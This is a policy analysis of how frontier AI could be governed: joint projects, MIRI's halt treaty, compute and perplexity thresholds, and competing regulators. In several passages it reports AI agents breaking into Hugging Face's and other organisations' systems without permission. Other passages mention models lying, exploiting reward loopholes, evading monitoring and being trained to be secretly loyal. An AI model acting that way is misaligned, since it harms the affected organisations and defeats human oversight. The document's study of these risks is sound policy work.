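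Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty allows exceptions. A member could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times what GPT-4 took, if the project approved and verified that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. The project would therefore license training as well as develop models, and a large training run elsewhere would not in itself show that a member had broken the treaty.

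The project would also contract the development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise take place. This would again separate knowledge of the model from decisions about it, because the company's engineers would see how it behaved during training, while the governments' representatives would vote on whether to release it. The atomic consultants thought it very important that the same organisation, and partly the same people, handle both development and control, and contracting gives up much of that benefit.

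As the customer, the project would have some advantages over an ordinary regulator. It could require access to staff and test results in the contract, and it could refuse to pay. It could also threaten to hire another company, but that threat would weaken if the other companies lost their experience with frontier training. The shutdown switches would help only if the people holding them knew when to use them.

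An authority that did the work itself would narrow the knowledge gap but not close it. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that even in a project directly controlled by the US government, the technical teams would be the first to know about a new danger. She proposes that they report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computation behind a model has grown by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on an agreed list.

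For emergencies she suggests copying CRITIC, the American system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees who disagreed with their superiors could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and a board of technical experts could refuse new training runs. A regulator would need similar channels, but would have to build them between itself and a company.

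### Leaving development in companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to leave both the work and many of the decisions with companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes a model in which people and governments worldwide would buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could invest up to some high limit, such as 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would set safety standards and could block dangerous products, but would promise not to seize the companies. Bostrom thinks the present situation is already roughly like this, so the model would be quick to adopt.

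Bostrom's case against an Intelsat for AGI is mostly practical. Negotiating a treaty takes longer than selling shares, and governments might struggle to find the money. Selling shares would also give wealthy and powerful investors a personal interest in stopping the host government from taking over. He concedes that other countries might see a government-run project as more legitimate, and might prefer one whose profits the United States did not tax.

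The model puts decisions closer to the people with technical knowledge, which matters if AI develops quickly. Bostrom compares this to a military campaign, which depends on the judgement of commanders in the field because nobody can run it by regulation. But he accepts that effective oversight might require government representatives inside the company, or a board that monitors it continuously. Under both his model and Intelsat for AGI, officials therefore have to try to understand what a company's engineers are doing. The two models differ mainly in who owns the project and who makes the final decisions.

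A company with shareholders in many countries would have more reason to care about harm abroad, but Bostrom still expects profit to strongly influence its decisions. If several companies compete, one may turn down a harmful product and another may sell it instead. He therefore also describes a version in which governments favour a single company and hold back its competitors. That company could pause without losing its lead, as a joint project could, so the benefit of having no rival does not depend on public ownership. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several.

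### What a single project would lose

The usual objection to a joint project is that it would be slow and bureaucratic. Forethought lists this among its main doubts about its own proposal and warns that incompetence could end in AI systems taking control. Brundage accepts that his project might become "a huge, ineffective bureaucracy" and wants a plan for winding it down if it does. The atomic consultants hoped that interesting work would attract good people, but OpenAI and Anthropic already offer AI researchers interesting work. A project that banned all outside frontier training would probably have no trouble recruiting, because researchers could do that work nowhere else. But it would also have less reason to improve, because its staff couldn't leave to do the same work elsewhere.

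A single project would probably also try fewer approaches. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed to address this by leaving as much research as possible outside the Authority. It called it a "fortunate circumstance" that dangerous work could be separated from safe work, and that so much of the work was safe. That separation is harder in AI, because research on how the most capable models fail is among the work that most needs a variety of approaches, and much of it requires access to those models. Brundage would let outside scientists study them on site or through controlled connections, which would help, but the project would still decide what they could see.

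Oppenheimer described another way for a project to lose variety. When a laboratory mixes open-ended research with development work, the people doing each look down on the other, and one group soon takes over. When Enrico Fermi arrived at Los Alamos, he was somewhat horrified that people there were "actually interested in developing atomic weapons". In a joint AI project, staff who wanted to build the next model could similarly crowd out those who wanted to understand the current one.

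The project would also have fewer outsiders able to expose its mistakes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises this concern about Western countries merging their frontier work while China stays outside. Competitors have the skill to find faults in each other's models and something to gain by publicising them. They may also publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. Without competitors, someone inside the project could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them.

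The 2024 analysis found it "very unclear" whether merging would be good or bad. Western companies would no longer race each other, but China might speed up in response, and regulation could slow a race between companies without merging them. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on them, but spies would try harder to get in. Forethought's best guess was that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project could promise to share its models and accept checks on its power, but it could break those promises more easily than a company under pressure from competitors could.

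That judgement depends partly on how dangerous AI itself is. The researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) below 10%, and noted that many others' estimates were higher. They acknowledged that the risks of AI systems taking control or of dangerous technology spreading could, if large enough, outweigh the risk from concentrated power.

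The organisation's 2026 note tentatively favours an international project. This is less of a reversal than it seems, because one of the alternatives it considers is a project run by the United States alone, and a coalition would spread power more widely than that. A coalition would also include some of the critics that a single national project lacks. A Japanese or German engineer inside the project would have the skill to notice American misconduct and a government that wanted to hear about it. But if the project hired an American company that restricted sensitive work to American staff for security reasons, the other members would have to rely on what the company chose to tell them.

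## The case for a few limits that need little knowledge

Supporters of a joint project want the authority to employ the people who know how frontier models behave. MIRI, the nonprofit that drafted a halt agreement, thinks even those people do not know enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give its reason for a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: "Nobody knows how to align advanced AIs to human values." They add that "nobody" includes regulators and any international standards body. If they are right, an authority that tries to steer development can only guess, and it should stop development until somebody has learned more.

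### Stopping instead of steering

The argument starts from the weights that training produces. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do in a situation unlike its training, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers have tried and failed to stop current models from lying to users, exploiting loopholes in their tasks or answering forbidden requests. Scher and colleagues infer that somebody will probably build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, before anyone can control it.

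A licensing authority in this position would have to decide whether a developer's evidence of safety was good enough, and nobody could tell it what evidence would suffice. An authority enforcing a halt needs to judge only that no developer has such evidence yet. Some people inside the companies come close to that judgement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* quotes Jakub Pachocki as believing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped for voluntary slowdowns, though, rather than an enforced halt.

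Scher and colleagues want to stop early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. An authority that waited for a clear warning might act too late. It would then have to control everyone running the dangerous model as well as everyone training a new one, and that would require far more intrusive inspection.

Advocates of a halt accept that it would give up useful AI, perhaps for decades, but answer that no other field would tolerate even a 10% chance of human extinction. The exact figure matters little to this argument because extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. Whether a halt would lower the risk matters more. A secret project might continue, and a long halt would deprive safety researchers of the newest models.

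The authority would also have to know when to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years and broadly agree on which methods work. Someone would have to judge whether that point had come, so a halt only postpones the hardest question about safety.

### What MIRI's draft would ban

The draft agreement MIRI published in November 2025 relies mainly on compute thresholds. MIRI's *Summary* of it adds a lower limit for post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant that can reason and follow instructions.

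| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, in one cluster | Only in monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips designed for AI work, cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. The upper limit is strict by the standards of recent models. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much computation as the limit allows in 2023, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

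An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous vote. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, watch permitted training runs and keep the limits up to date. Anyone planning a run in the middle band would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP, and would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body could pause the run if it found something alarming.

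FLOP are attractive because an inspector can estimate them from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, without assessing the model, though finding and watching the chips is a separate difficulty. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce especially dangerous abilities. They set the limit low, at 10²⁴, because they expect a limit set too high to do far more harm than one set too low.

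### Why a fixed limit can beat a price

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a more exact version of this reasoning in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). He compared two ways to control a firm whose costs the regulator does not know. The regulator can fix a quantity, such as the tonnes of pollution a factory may emit, or set a price, such as a tax on each tonne, and let the firm choose the quantity. A tax uses the firm's knowledge of its own costs, because a factory that can cut pollution cheaply will cut more. A limit does not use that knowledge, but it makes the amount of pollution certain.

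For AI, the quantity could be the amount of restraint that developers exercise, such as the computation they forgo. Restraint benefits the world and costs the developers something. In Weitzman's model, the expected advantage of a price over a fixed limit is

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

where:

- Δ is the advantage of the price, so a negative Δ means that the limit does better;
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, which is what one more unit of restraint costs developers;
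- C″ is the rate at which that marginal cost rises as restraint increases;
- B″ is the rate at which the marginal benefit of restraint changes as restraint increases. It is normally negative, because the first precautions prevent the most harm. The further it is below zero, the more sharply harm mounts when restraint falls short.

Suppose σ² = 4 and C″ = 1, for example because the regulator's cost estimate is always wrong by 2 per unit in one direction or the other. If restraint costs 2 more per unit than expected, developers facing a fixed price will exercise two units less of it. The formula's second term, 4/2 = 2, is what society gains by letting them adjust to their true costs, and the first term is what it loses because the amount of restraint varies.

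With B″ = −3, the first term is 4 × (−3)/2 = −6, so Δ = −6 + 2 = −4 and the limit is better. With B″ = −0.5, the first term is −1, so Δ = −1 + 2 = +1 and the price is better. The regulator is equally ignorant in both cases, but the limit does better in the first because a shortfall does much more damage.

If the damage curve for AI is steep, going slightly too far could turn a tolerable risk into a disaster. Scher and colleagues expect something like this because they fear that once AI systems can do AI research, they could produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. A tax on computation would be a poor defence against that, since a company that expected to win the race might pay it. For ordinary harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, each extra mistake probably does about as much damage as the last. Making developers pay for such mistakes would work better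 than a ban.

Weitzman's result is weaker support than it first appears for the claim that ignorance favours limits. Because σ² multiplies both terms, greater uncertainty about costs makes the choice between a price and a limit matter more but never changes which is better. Neither a price nor a limit responds to errors about the benefit of restraint, so these errors drop out of the formula, provided they are unrelated to errors about its cost.

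In AI, however, the two kinds of error are probably related. A model that turns out more capable than expected is more expensive to hold back and more dangerous to release. Under a fixed price, developers would then show the least restraint with the most dangerous models. Allowing for this link strengthens the case for a limit.

The formula does not show where the curve is steep. Weitzman's regulator at least knows on average where costs and benefits balance, whereas MIRI's has to guess and leave a wide margin. MIRI's regulator also limits danger only indirectly, by limiting FLOP, and the danger from a given number of FLOP changes from year to year.

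### How a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. After t years, a capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²⁴/3ᵗ. It reaches the lower threshold of 10²² when 3ᵗ = 100, or

t = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

At that point, anyone could train the model without telling the authority. The chip limit weakens at the same rate. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format developers commonly use for training. The last column of this table assumes sixteen H100s running at half that speed.

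| Years from now | FLOP for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |

A cluster small enough to escape monitoring is almost useless for training such a model today. In four years, a cluster that small could train one in under three weeks. If the trend continued long enough, home computers would become dangerous too. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

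The factor of three is uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed had halved about every eight months. Their range was roughly five to fourteen months, so the 4.2 years could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.8.

Later evidence points towards the faster end, although it mostly measures what models can do, not how efficiently developers train them. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of general ability began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, thought that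 most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If training efficiency also improved at twice the old rate, it would multiply by nine each year instead of three, and the 4.2 years would shrink to 2.1.

Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. The authority could plan for a steady threefold improvement each year by lowering its thresholds annually, but a jump might come without warning. Another approach to building AI might need so little computation that it would fall below any threshold.

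Some progress doesn't come from training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI assumed models would improve through ever larger pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. But companies had begun to get better answers by giving a model more computation each time someone used it. MIRI's limit on post-training covers some of the training behind such reasoning models, but not the computation they use to answer.

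The Coalition Technical Body would therefore have to revise the thresholds repeatedly. It could test new models in secret to help it decide. In an emergency, its head could change key thresholds for up to thirty days, after which the Executive Council would have to approve the change. Either superpower could veto a stricter limit. Testing models to set the thresholds would already be part of a licensing authority's work.

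### Recognising a forbidden idea

To slow the drift, MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training. The research restrictions cover work on more efficient AI chips, methods for spreading a training run over many sites, and training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or greatly reduce the computation such systems need. The draft exempts work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computation.

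This rule requires a different kind of knowledge than a limit on FLOP does. Suppose a hospital's research team finds a way of choosing training data that lets it build a tool for reading X-rays with a tenth of the computation. The tool is a permitted narrow application, but if the method also works for general-purpose models, it is the sort of discovery the draft forbids. The team may not know whether the method works for those models, and an inspector could find out only by trying it or by understanding it at least as well as the team does.

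Scher and colleagues propose a partial solution in which the authority would keep a list of approved training methods, and inspectors of medium-sized runs would check that developers used nothing else. An inspector can check a method against the list without judging how dangerous the method is. But experts would still have to decide which methods to list, and the researcher with a cheaper method would again have to convince officials before using it. The list also would not cover runs below 10²² FLOP, which are large enough to test many ideas.

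For those, the draft relies on watching people. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. States would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. The precedents include the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and a centre that gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Control of the fuel reinforced nuclear secrecy, but a better training algorithm works on chips that people already own.

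In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI founders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever objected that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers their proposal would grant, but answer that without a halt, as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which they consider a far greater danger to freedom. Even if that is true, surveillance of researchers demands much more than checking a few numbers.

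One of the draft's assumptions may also no longer hold. The draft concentrates on training and leaves people free to use existing models, but Scher and colleagues warn that this would not be enough once a model could do a substantial part of AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI systems have already begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. If permitted models can find forbidden algorithms, inspectors will need to know what people use their chips for, not only whether they are training something.

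### The dispute over a single yardstick

One response to a drifting threshold is to measure something that drifts less. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who had both warned about surveillance in 2023, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that developers agree on "evolving limits" to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as a shared measure, as Pachocki (2026) had recommended eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

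Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A model that is as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among four equally likely ones has a perplexity of 4. (Models in fact predict tokens, which are often only parts of words.) Researchers usually work with its logarithm, the pretraining loss:

loss = −average of ln p, and perplexity = e^loss

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured its models on some of its own unpublished source code, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives GPT-3.5's loss as about 0.99.

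Loss has an advantage over FLOP because it measures a result. If a developer uses a more efficient algorithm to train a better predictor with the same computation, the loss falls but the FLOP count stays the same. A limit on loss would therefore catch much of the progress that makes compute thresholds go out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

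But loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have prevented very little of that progress.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this the first of three objections on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss "an excellent research tool" and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the comparisons he used. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 against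 o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates how easy this might be with a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, yet it would do worse at predicting ordinary text because it would never predict a word like "zero". Soviet factories gamed their output targets in a similar way. An authority could forbid such tricks, but its inspectors would then have to distinguish them from honest design choices.

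Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. In this stage, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. If the tasks are badly designed, the model can learn to earn the reward in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of these tasks and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic's reply also raises the worry that developers could spend the delay finding better ways to train, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

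Pachocki had already acknowledged some of these problems, including the one about progress outside pretraining. He also conceded that different companies' figures are hard to compare. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. An international authority could require everyone to use the same test text, but it would still have to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

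Even a perfect measurement would not show the authority where to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Altman and Brockman named no number for the first limit, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, but it is a fair criticism of a limit that nobody has yet set. *There is no IQ for AI* warns that a single score can also mislead people into thinking they will see danger coming and can wait until then to act.

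Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and would include it in a larger set of measures. Kaplan wants to track three other things alongside it: how capable a model is once training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are much closer to what people fear, but harder to measure. A computer can calculate loss in a routine test, but skilled testers have to think of ways a model might evade monitoring. If the model fails at the ones they try, they may only have missed one that would work.

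The authority could set a threshold for loss or FLOP and send in such testers whenever a developer reached it. Altman and Brockman's second principle requires something similar, because somebody has to decide whether a developer's safeguards are adequate before the developer may continue. A body that made those decisions would be a licensing authority rather than the enforcer of a simple halt, and it would need the understanding of safety that MIRI says nobody has.

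## The case for several overseers that check one another

If nobody yet knows how to make frontier models safe, even a careful overseer will make mistakes, and somebody else has to be able to notice them. Polycentric oversight divides the work among several partly independent bodies that can check one another. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the idea famous through her studies of how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and water. Supporters expect several bodies to learn more than one would, because they can try different rules, see different facts and expose one another's errors.

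The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to the case for several overseers. OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that, after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observed in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

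But that is an argument for sharing reports, and a single authority that received every developer's reports would see more incidents than anyone does now. The case for several overseers depends more on how differently experts can interpret the same incident. The Panel treated the break-in mainly as a failure of alignment. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objected that it was a failure of corporate oversight and that the Panel had neglected legal liability, a remedy with a long record. The disagreement is narrower than the title suggests, because the Panel had called overlooked cybersecurity the immediate lesson when it announced its findings in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. Still, the Panel's interpretation favours research on training methods, while the paper's favours lawsuits. If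 the Panel had been the only body with power, its emphasis would have decided which remedy the world tried.

### How decision rules produce errors

Adding judges does not always reduce mistakes. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in what they called a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve it. The structure affects how individual mistakes add up, and also which mistakes individuals make, because it determines who gathers which information and who passes it to whom.

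Suppose a reviewer clears 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones, and a second, equally good reviewer makes mistakes independently of the first. If p is the chance that one reviewer clears a model, the model passes with probability p² when both must clear it and 1 − (1 − p)² when either is enough. The table also includes a panel of three that decides by majority, which passes a model with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

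| Rule | Safe models cleared | Dangerous models cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree | 81% | 4% |
| Two reviewers, either is enough | 99% | 36% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 97% | 10% |

If a single overseer would mistakenly approve 20% of dangerous models, adding a second who errs equally often but independently would reduce that share to 4% if both must approve a model, but raise it to 36% if approval from either is enough.

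If ten models in every hundred are dangerous, requiring both reviewers to approve a release stops 1.6 more dangerous models than a single reviewer would, but also 8.1 more safe ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a safe one. It easily does if the danger is a pandemic, but probably doesn't if it is bad tax advice. A majority vote of three reviewers stops more dangerous models and fewer safe ones than a single reviewer, but takes three times the work. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) includes the cost of each extra evaluation in calculating how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. That cost is high for frontier AI because few people can do the work.

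These figures also hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both reviewers miss the same dangerous models, they clear the same 20% and the second review adds nothing. A partial overlap also removes much of the benefit. Suppose 10% of dangerous models have a fault that no existing test reveals, and the reviewers miss the others independently, so that each still clears 20% in total. Together they would then clear about 11%, not 4%, and adding more such reviewers could not bring the figure below 10%.

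Overseers of AI could easily share blind spots, since they may use the same tests, hire from the same few companies and depend on a developer for access. The Panel, for instance, drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR. OpenAI had engaged METR, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes that review as brief and confined to a specific set of questions. The Panel's account would miss anything that none of these sources examined. To benefit from a second reviewer, governments would have to give it its own access and methods.

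### What earlier treaties suggest

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of international organisations and found two considerations that favour a central body. The first is political power. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to HFCs, which are potent greenhouse gases. No body had the authority to settle this conflict between ozone policy and climate policy, and states took almost three decades to amend the treaty. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, is so powerful that environmental negotiators avoid trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

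The second argument for a central body is efficiency. Separate bodies each have to hire scarce machine-learning experts, and poorer states and campaign groups cannot afford to attend all their meetings. A central body would make it easier for these states and groups to take part.

Cihon and his co-authors argue against centralisation on the grounds that many states take a long time to agree. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut. That is more than seven years, whereas a compute threshold would be obsolete in about four at the rate of algorithmic progress MIRI's researchers assume.

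A central body may also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one institution to win over, its founding rules are hard to change, and when it fails, everything that depends on it fails too. With several bodies, all of them would have to fail at once to cause the same damage. Powerful interests can still lobby them, however, because they can afford to send people to every one.

Strict rules also keep states from joining. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. A central AI body would probably also have to choose between binding rules and the membership of the United States and China. States that would refuse a single broad agreement might still join some of several narrower ones.

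The historical evidence on coordination is mixed. Separate trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, but this took decades. Cihon and colleagues concluded that the design of a central body matters more than whether one exists, and warned that a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

In the fragmented arrangement they described, each organisation gathers information on its own subject and acts within its own mandate, so nobody has to combine all the information. They suggested surveying experts and analysing official documents to see whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies cooperate and whether any of them fills the gaps. An existing organisation, such as the OECD's AI observatory, could review the results, and governments would then decide whether to centralise further. This process would reveal contradictions in the written rules, but it would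 be much less likely to reveal that every body had overlooked the same dangerous ability in an AI system.

### Regulators that compete

Another approach creates competition among the regulators themselves. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed that governments decide what outcomes they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, and could develop their own monitoring tools or methods of assessing risk. They would not compete on how far they met public goals, because the government would set the goals and check the results. (Jack Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which such a regulator would oversee.)

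The private regulator would gather detailed information about how a developer works and act on it day to day. The government would gather information only about results, and act by granting or withdrawing licences. It could therefore know much less than a conventional regulator, much as the users of tin in Hayek's example need to know only its price. Hadfield and Clark point out in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that regulators would not need to coordinate worldwide, because they could adapt their services to the outcomes each country required. Hadfield and Clark accept that the system would not suit every circumstance.

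A system in which developers choose among regulators, and the government judges those regulators by results, would struggle with catastrophic risk because catastrophes are too rare to measure. Suppose a careful regulator keeps the chance of a catastrophe to one in a thousand each year, and a careless one allows one in a hundred. After ten years, the careful regulator would have a 99% chance of a clean record and the careless one a 90% chance. The government would probably see no difference, and developers would choose whichever was cheaper. To tell the two apart, the government would have to examine their methods, which requires the expertise it had hoped to do without. The system can work as intended for fraud, failed safeguards and deleted files, which happen often enough to measure.

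*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapts the idea to American law. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers would join voluntarily and, once certified, would be protected from lawsuits over harm that others caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not cover harm done by a company's own systems, so OpenAI could still have faced a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, which its agents carried out during internal tests.

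Ball expects private bodies to know more about developers than a government agency could. They could specialise, adopt new technology faster and use AI to run audits. Companies might also trust them with commercial secrets they would hide from an aggressive regulator. A private body could pass safety findings from one developer to another, which companies hesitate to do directly for fear of breaking competition law. The commission would know much less about the models. It would investigate the private bodies, renew their licences periodically and revoke the licence of any that had been negligent.

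Ball also has political reasons for preferring several bodies. A single regulator would depend on the companies' expertise and tend to defer to them. It would also give teachers, doctors, lawyers and members of every other profession that AI threatens one place to lobby for restrictions. Private bodies that had to compete for members would have more reason to keep their rules simple, but also more reason to keep them lenient. Ball would counter that leniency with a harsh penalty for choosing a lax regulator.

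The United States may be moving towards one private regulator instead of several. In July 2026, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry and the Trump administration could soon agree on a body resembling FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. One private regulator might have the expertise Ball wants, but there would be no competing regulator to try a different standard or to show that the first regulator's standard was failing.

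### Giving somebody the power to stop

Rosenbacke and his co-authors start from a different complaint, that outsiders who examine frontier models today have no power beyond issuing warnings. They call their arrangement polycentric because developers, governments, investors and the businesses that use AI each control something the others do not. A pension fund can refuse to invest, a hospital can refuse to buy, and a legislature can attach conditions to a defence budget.

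Each company would record its important decisions before acting on them, with the evidence, any objections and the name of the person who decided. A supervisory team inside the company would read the full record, including the names of those who objected, and the public would see a summary with the name of the person responsible. Companies would also publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A widening gap between the two would suggest that a company was starting new models before anyone had properly examined the old ones, though neither figure measures safety.

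The supervisors would have the power to stop very large training runs, the release of highly capable models, and the use of autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. Developers would pay them through a common fund, so no company would employ its own supervisor. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Enron, whose auditor earned millions from the company and approved its false accounts. The same conflict of interest could arise in a regulatory market, where developers choose and pay their regulators.

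For now, they ask only that companies publish this information voluntarily, and they leave the power to stop a model to later contracts and laws. They admit that a contract would not bind a company that withdrew or moved its work abroad, and that supervisors may hold back their strongest powers. The Swiss financial regulator raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. Nobody has yet tested the proposal on an AI company.

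### Lax regulators and missing mandates

A developer that can choose its regulator will be tempted to choose the most lenient one. In the earlier example, approval from either of the two overseers would then be enough, and 36% of dangerous models would pass. The real figure could be higher, because the developer would not choose at random.

Under Ball's remedy, if a regulator's negligence let one client cause serious harm, the commission would revoke the regulator's licence, and every company the regulator had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax regulators. The threat would be less credible if a regulator had certified most of the industry, because revoking its licence would expose nearly every frontier developer to lawsuits at once. The remedy also works best after a visible failure, which would be too late for the worst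 risks.

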